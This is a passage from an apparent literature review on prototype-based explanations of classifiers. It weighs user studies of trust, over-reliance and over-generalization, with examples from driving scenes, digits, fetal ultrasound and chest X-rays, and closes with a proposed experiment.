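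On ten ordinary scenes, where the car drove safely, the groups gave similar safety ratings. On ten scenes with new kinds of road and red obstacles, where the car failed, people who had seen the prototypes gave lower ratings. Vamshi and Yang report this difference without a significance test. It may also be that people didn't understand the program better, but simply distrusted any scene that looked unlike the prototypes. That rule is sensible, and it would work well in this study because every failure happened in an altered environment and every success in the ordinary one. The study therefore can't show whether prototypes help people tell a dangerous unfamiliar road from a harmless one.

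### Confidence and over-reliance

An explanation can also do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing an initially correct decision after receiving wrong advice from an AI system. Measuring it requires recording people's decisions before they see the advice. Ford and Keane's participants saw the network's answer from the start, so their results don't measure over-reliance directly. The typical examples improved participants' judgments but did not significantly change how much participants trusted the network.

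A study of pregnancy scans comes closer. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, calls it the field's only test of prototype explanations with clinicians. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a network's predictions, and then with its explanations too. The network was based on ProtoPNet, so its prototypes were probably parts of images.

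The predictions reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations did not reduce it significantly further, and some clinicians did worse with them than without. The clinicians became more confident, but their trust in the network and reliance on it did not change significantly. The study had only ten participants, so it can't rule out a small benefit or a small increase in reliance. Still, the results are a reason to doubt confidence as a measure of success.

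People's confidence can still give some indication of whether their answer is right. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, people who saw explanations based on parts of birds rated their confidence on a four-point scale, averaging 2.95 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong.

Karolczak and Stefanowski expect prototypes to reduce over-reliance, arguing that a person who sees a prototype that doesn't match their own idea of the class will examine the prediction more carefully. They acknowledge that such benefits are largely unproven in practical, high-pressure settings. Ford and Keane's results support the argument in cases where the classifier is wrong and the input looks unlike the predicted class.

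The argument fails when the input and the prototype share the feature that caused the classifier's error. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate chest drains with collapsed lungs, and wrongly reports a collapsed lung in a patient whose drain is there for another reason. The prototype of "collapsed lung" will probably show a drain too. The two X-rays look alike, and a doctor may take the resemblance as support for the wrong diagnosis.

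### Do people over-generalize from typical examples?

A person who sees only typical examples may conclude that the whole class looks like them. Kim and colleagues proposed criticisms because they believed prototypes alone are "rarely sufficient" to convey a complex dataset.

Karolczak and Stefanowski present the representativeness heuristic as one reason prototypes are easy to understand. People using this heuristic judge how likely something is to belong to a category by comparing it with a mental prototype. The same habit could lead them to over-generalize, rejecting an unusual member of a class because it doesn't resemble the example they were shown.

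Among these studies, only the pilot with four people provides experimental support. The participants did better when criticisms replaced some of the prototypes, as one would expect if prototypes alone give too narrow an idea of a group, but the difference is far too small to be convincing.

Ford and Keane's data suggest otherwise. If people had over-generalized from the typical digits, they should have rejected more of the network's correct answers, especially for unusually shaped digits. But they rated correct answers almost the same as the other group did. This evidence is also limited, because the paper doesn't report how many of the correctly classified digits were unusual. There may have been few, since networks tend to make more errors on unusual inputs.

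Belief projection suggests that the risk of over-generalizing from an example depends on what people already know. An engineer who has seen thousands of 7s won't be misled by one upright example, but a person who has never seen Kannada script has only the example to judge from. If so, people are most likely to over-generalize about unfamiliar classes, where typical examples also seem to help most.

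People who know a class well can still be wrong about how the classifier handles it. A doctor knows that a lung can collapse in a patient without a chest drain, but may still assume that the classifier recognizes such cases as well as it recognizes the prototype, which shows a drain. A second prototype would not correct this assumption unless it were shown with the classifier's output or the classifier's accuracy on similar cases.

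A good test of over-generalization needs a class with several known clusters. None of the following five studies compared prototypes that represent every cluster with prototypes that omit one:

| Study | Examples that participants saw | Share of model decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | a set of images for each group | no model decisions |
| Hase and Bansal | the most similar of 20 or 40 prototypes per class | half |
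| Yang, Vong and colleagues | two images per category | two thirds |
| Ford and Keane | three images from the predicted class | half |
| Vamshi and Yang | one scene per action | half |

Some of the classes probably had several clusters. A car may brake for a sharp bend or for an obstacle, and one scene can't show both. Vamshi and Yang criticize medoids for ignoring classes with several clusters, yet their method also returns a single prototype for each action. In Ford and Keane's study, a digit that people write in two ways would have only one median image. The three examples would probably show only the more common form, or shapes between the two. Hase and Bansal's network had enough prototypes to represent many clusters, but participants saw only one of them at a time.

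The X-rays of collapsed lungs would suit an experiment because radiologists have already labelled which images show a chest drain. One group of doctors could see a single prototype with a drain, and a second could see one prototype with a drain and one without. A third could see both prototypes and the classifier's accuracy on X-rays with and without a drain. All three groups would then predict the classifier's output on new X-rays, half of which the classifier gets wrong. If people over-generalize about the classifier from a typical example, the first group should do worse than the third mainly on patients without a drain.
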